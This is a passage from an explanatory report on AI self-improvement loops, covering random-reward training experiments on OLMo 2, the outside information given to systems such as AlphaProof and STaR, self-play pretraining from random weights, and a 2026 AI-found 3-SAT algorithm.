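With 16 answers, this amount is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. Random rewards lose this amount on average, so a model that is usually right loses less. But they lose the entire signal, whatever n is. The formula can explain why strong models train more smoothly under random rewards, but not where their improvement comes from.

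Mao and colleagues tested random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used two copies of OLMo 2, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. One came from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text. The other had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a curated, task-focused mixture. Mao and colleagues saved a set of the earlier copy's answers with coin-flip rewards and trained both copies on that same set, 16 times each. They did the same with a set of the later copy's answers.

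| Source of the answers | Copy trained | Score before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later copy gained more from identical answers and rewards, so the difference must come from the model. The average gains are a fairer measure than the best of 16 runs, because finding the best run requires scoring them all against the true answers, which reintroduces the information that random rewards left out.

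The problems may hardly matter. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. The score of a model copy from later in training rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

Memorized test questions can't fully explain gains on newly generated problems. But these results favor the curation objection, because people selected the extra 5 billion tokens, which were only about 0.1% of what the model had already seen. Much of what later training appeared to teach may have come from those tokens. This may not show up in the starting score. Two copies of OLMo 2 both started at 3.5%, but under correct rewards one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

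For the loops in earlier sections, a gain on MATH-500 over a Qwen base model is therefore weak evidence of learning. For example, when Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers, its accuracy roughly doubled at first, but random rewards might have produced much of that rise. Comparing two methods on the same model is safer because both start with the same hidden advantages. Tests in invented languages, such as Strozzi's, avoid memorized questions.

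### What five systems received from outside

| System | Outside information | Left for the loop to find |
|---|---|---|
| *STaR* | Human questions, an answer key, a few worked examples | Reasoning for the other questions |
| AlphaProof | About a million human problems, a Gemini translator, human proofs for early training, Lean | Proofs of most of the 80 million statements |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | 17,503 contest problems, expert scores for proofs and for the verifier's analyses | Proofs, and labels for later proofs |
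| Self-Guided Self-Play | Translated human problems, filtering by GPT-5 mini, format examples from GPT-4.1 mini, a hand-tuned rubric, Lean | Proofs of the targets, and easier theorems leading to them |
| Strozzi's loop | A task generator and an interpreter | Programs that solve the tasks |

All five also began with a network already trained on human-made data, so the curation objection is right that none of them improved unaided. But while people gave AlphaProof and Self-Guided Self-Play the questions and a way to recognize a correct proof, nobody gave them proofs of most of the theorems they trained on. For these two, it is too strong to say that the loop only delivers what people supplied.

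Strozzi's loop had the least outside information and was the one whose coverage fell. Outside information may raise coverage, but so may compute, and AlphaProof, for example, had vastly more of it. A fair test would remove one advantage at a time from a large system and measure coverage each time.

### Starting from random weights

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed the pretrained model as well. They started with two small, randomly initialized networks. The proposer wrote programs in a minimal language where every string of instructions runs, and the learner trained to predict each program's output one byte at a time. Neither network trained on text, images or other natural data.

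If the proposer earned a reward for output that is hard to predict, it could simply produce random bytes. It is rewarded instead for programs that continue the learner's recent progress:

reward = |⟨g, P · Δ⟩|

Here g is the gradient of the learner's loss on the program's output, Δ is the change in the learner's parameters since the halfway point of training so far, and P rescales each parameter's contribution as the training algorithm does. Random bytes receive little reward because they push the parameters in inconsistent directions. Output the learner has already mastered also receives little because it produces almost no gradient.

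Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on natural data it had never seen. Its prediction error on text, images, music and speech fell steadily as they spent more compute on self-play, following the curve

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute and E is the level at which the error would stop falling. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much compute removed about 25% of the error above E. Published values for models trained directly on text are between 0.048 and 0.099. This doesn't make self-play a better way to learn text, because E is higher for a model that never sees the facts and vocabulary it has to predict.

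The learner also picked up new tasks from examples in its input, without further training. After enough examples, it could reverse strings and look up paired items almost perfectly, and it learned to add numbers. When Cowsik and colleagues drew programs from a fixed distribution that favored short ones, instead of training the proposer, prediction improved much more slowly and the learner showed little ability to learn from examples. The trained proposer was writing programs for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while a search of 164 million randomly drawn programs found none.

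For text and code, a hand-designed grammar produced better training data than self-play did. Self-play was better for images, music and speech, where the grammar was less suitable.

Self-play also sped up ordinary training. A network that started from the self-play learner converged after 320 million tokens of audio, compared with 496 million from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. But these totals exclude the self-play itself, which had a budget of up to 34 billion tokens. The difference in final error was also small.

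The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, while useful language models have billions. They could predict text to some extent, but this was far from being able to answer questions or solve competition problems. People also designed the programming language, chose the reward after trying several alternatives, and used prediction error on web text and DNA to select the training settings. The experiment shows that a loop can produce some general skill without human examples, but it does not yet show that this skill can grow into the kind the other loops start with.

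### What the discoveries of 2026 can show

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had not. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of a method for solving a standard logic problem faster than most experts thought possible. Nobody could have put that solution in the training data, so a model can produce more than its developers supplied.

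But we can't tell from this whether a self-improvement loop was responsible, because "no human input" describes how the model found the algorithm and doesn't cover how Anthropic trained it. The model could have combined ideas from published work, searched through a huge number of attempts, or used skills it gained by training on its own verified solutions.

To credit a loop with a new capability, we would need to know which problems and solutions went into training, what checked the model's attempts, and how well the starting model performs with the same amount of search. Chen, Wang and Qu note that outsiders know of laboratories' self-improvement work only from what the laboratories publish, and that this hides the most advanced systems in particular.
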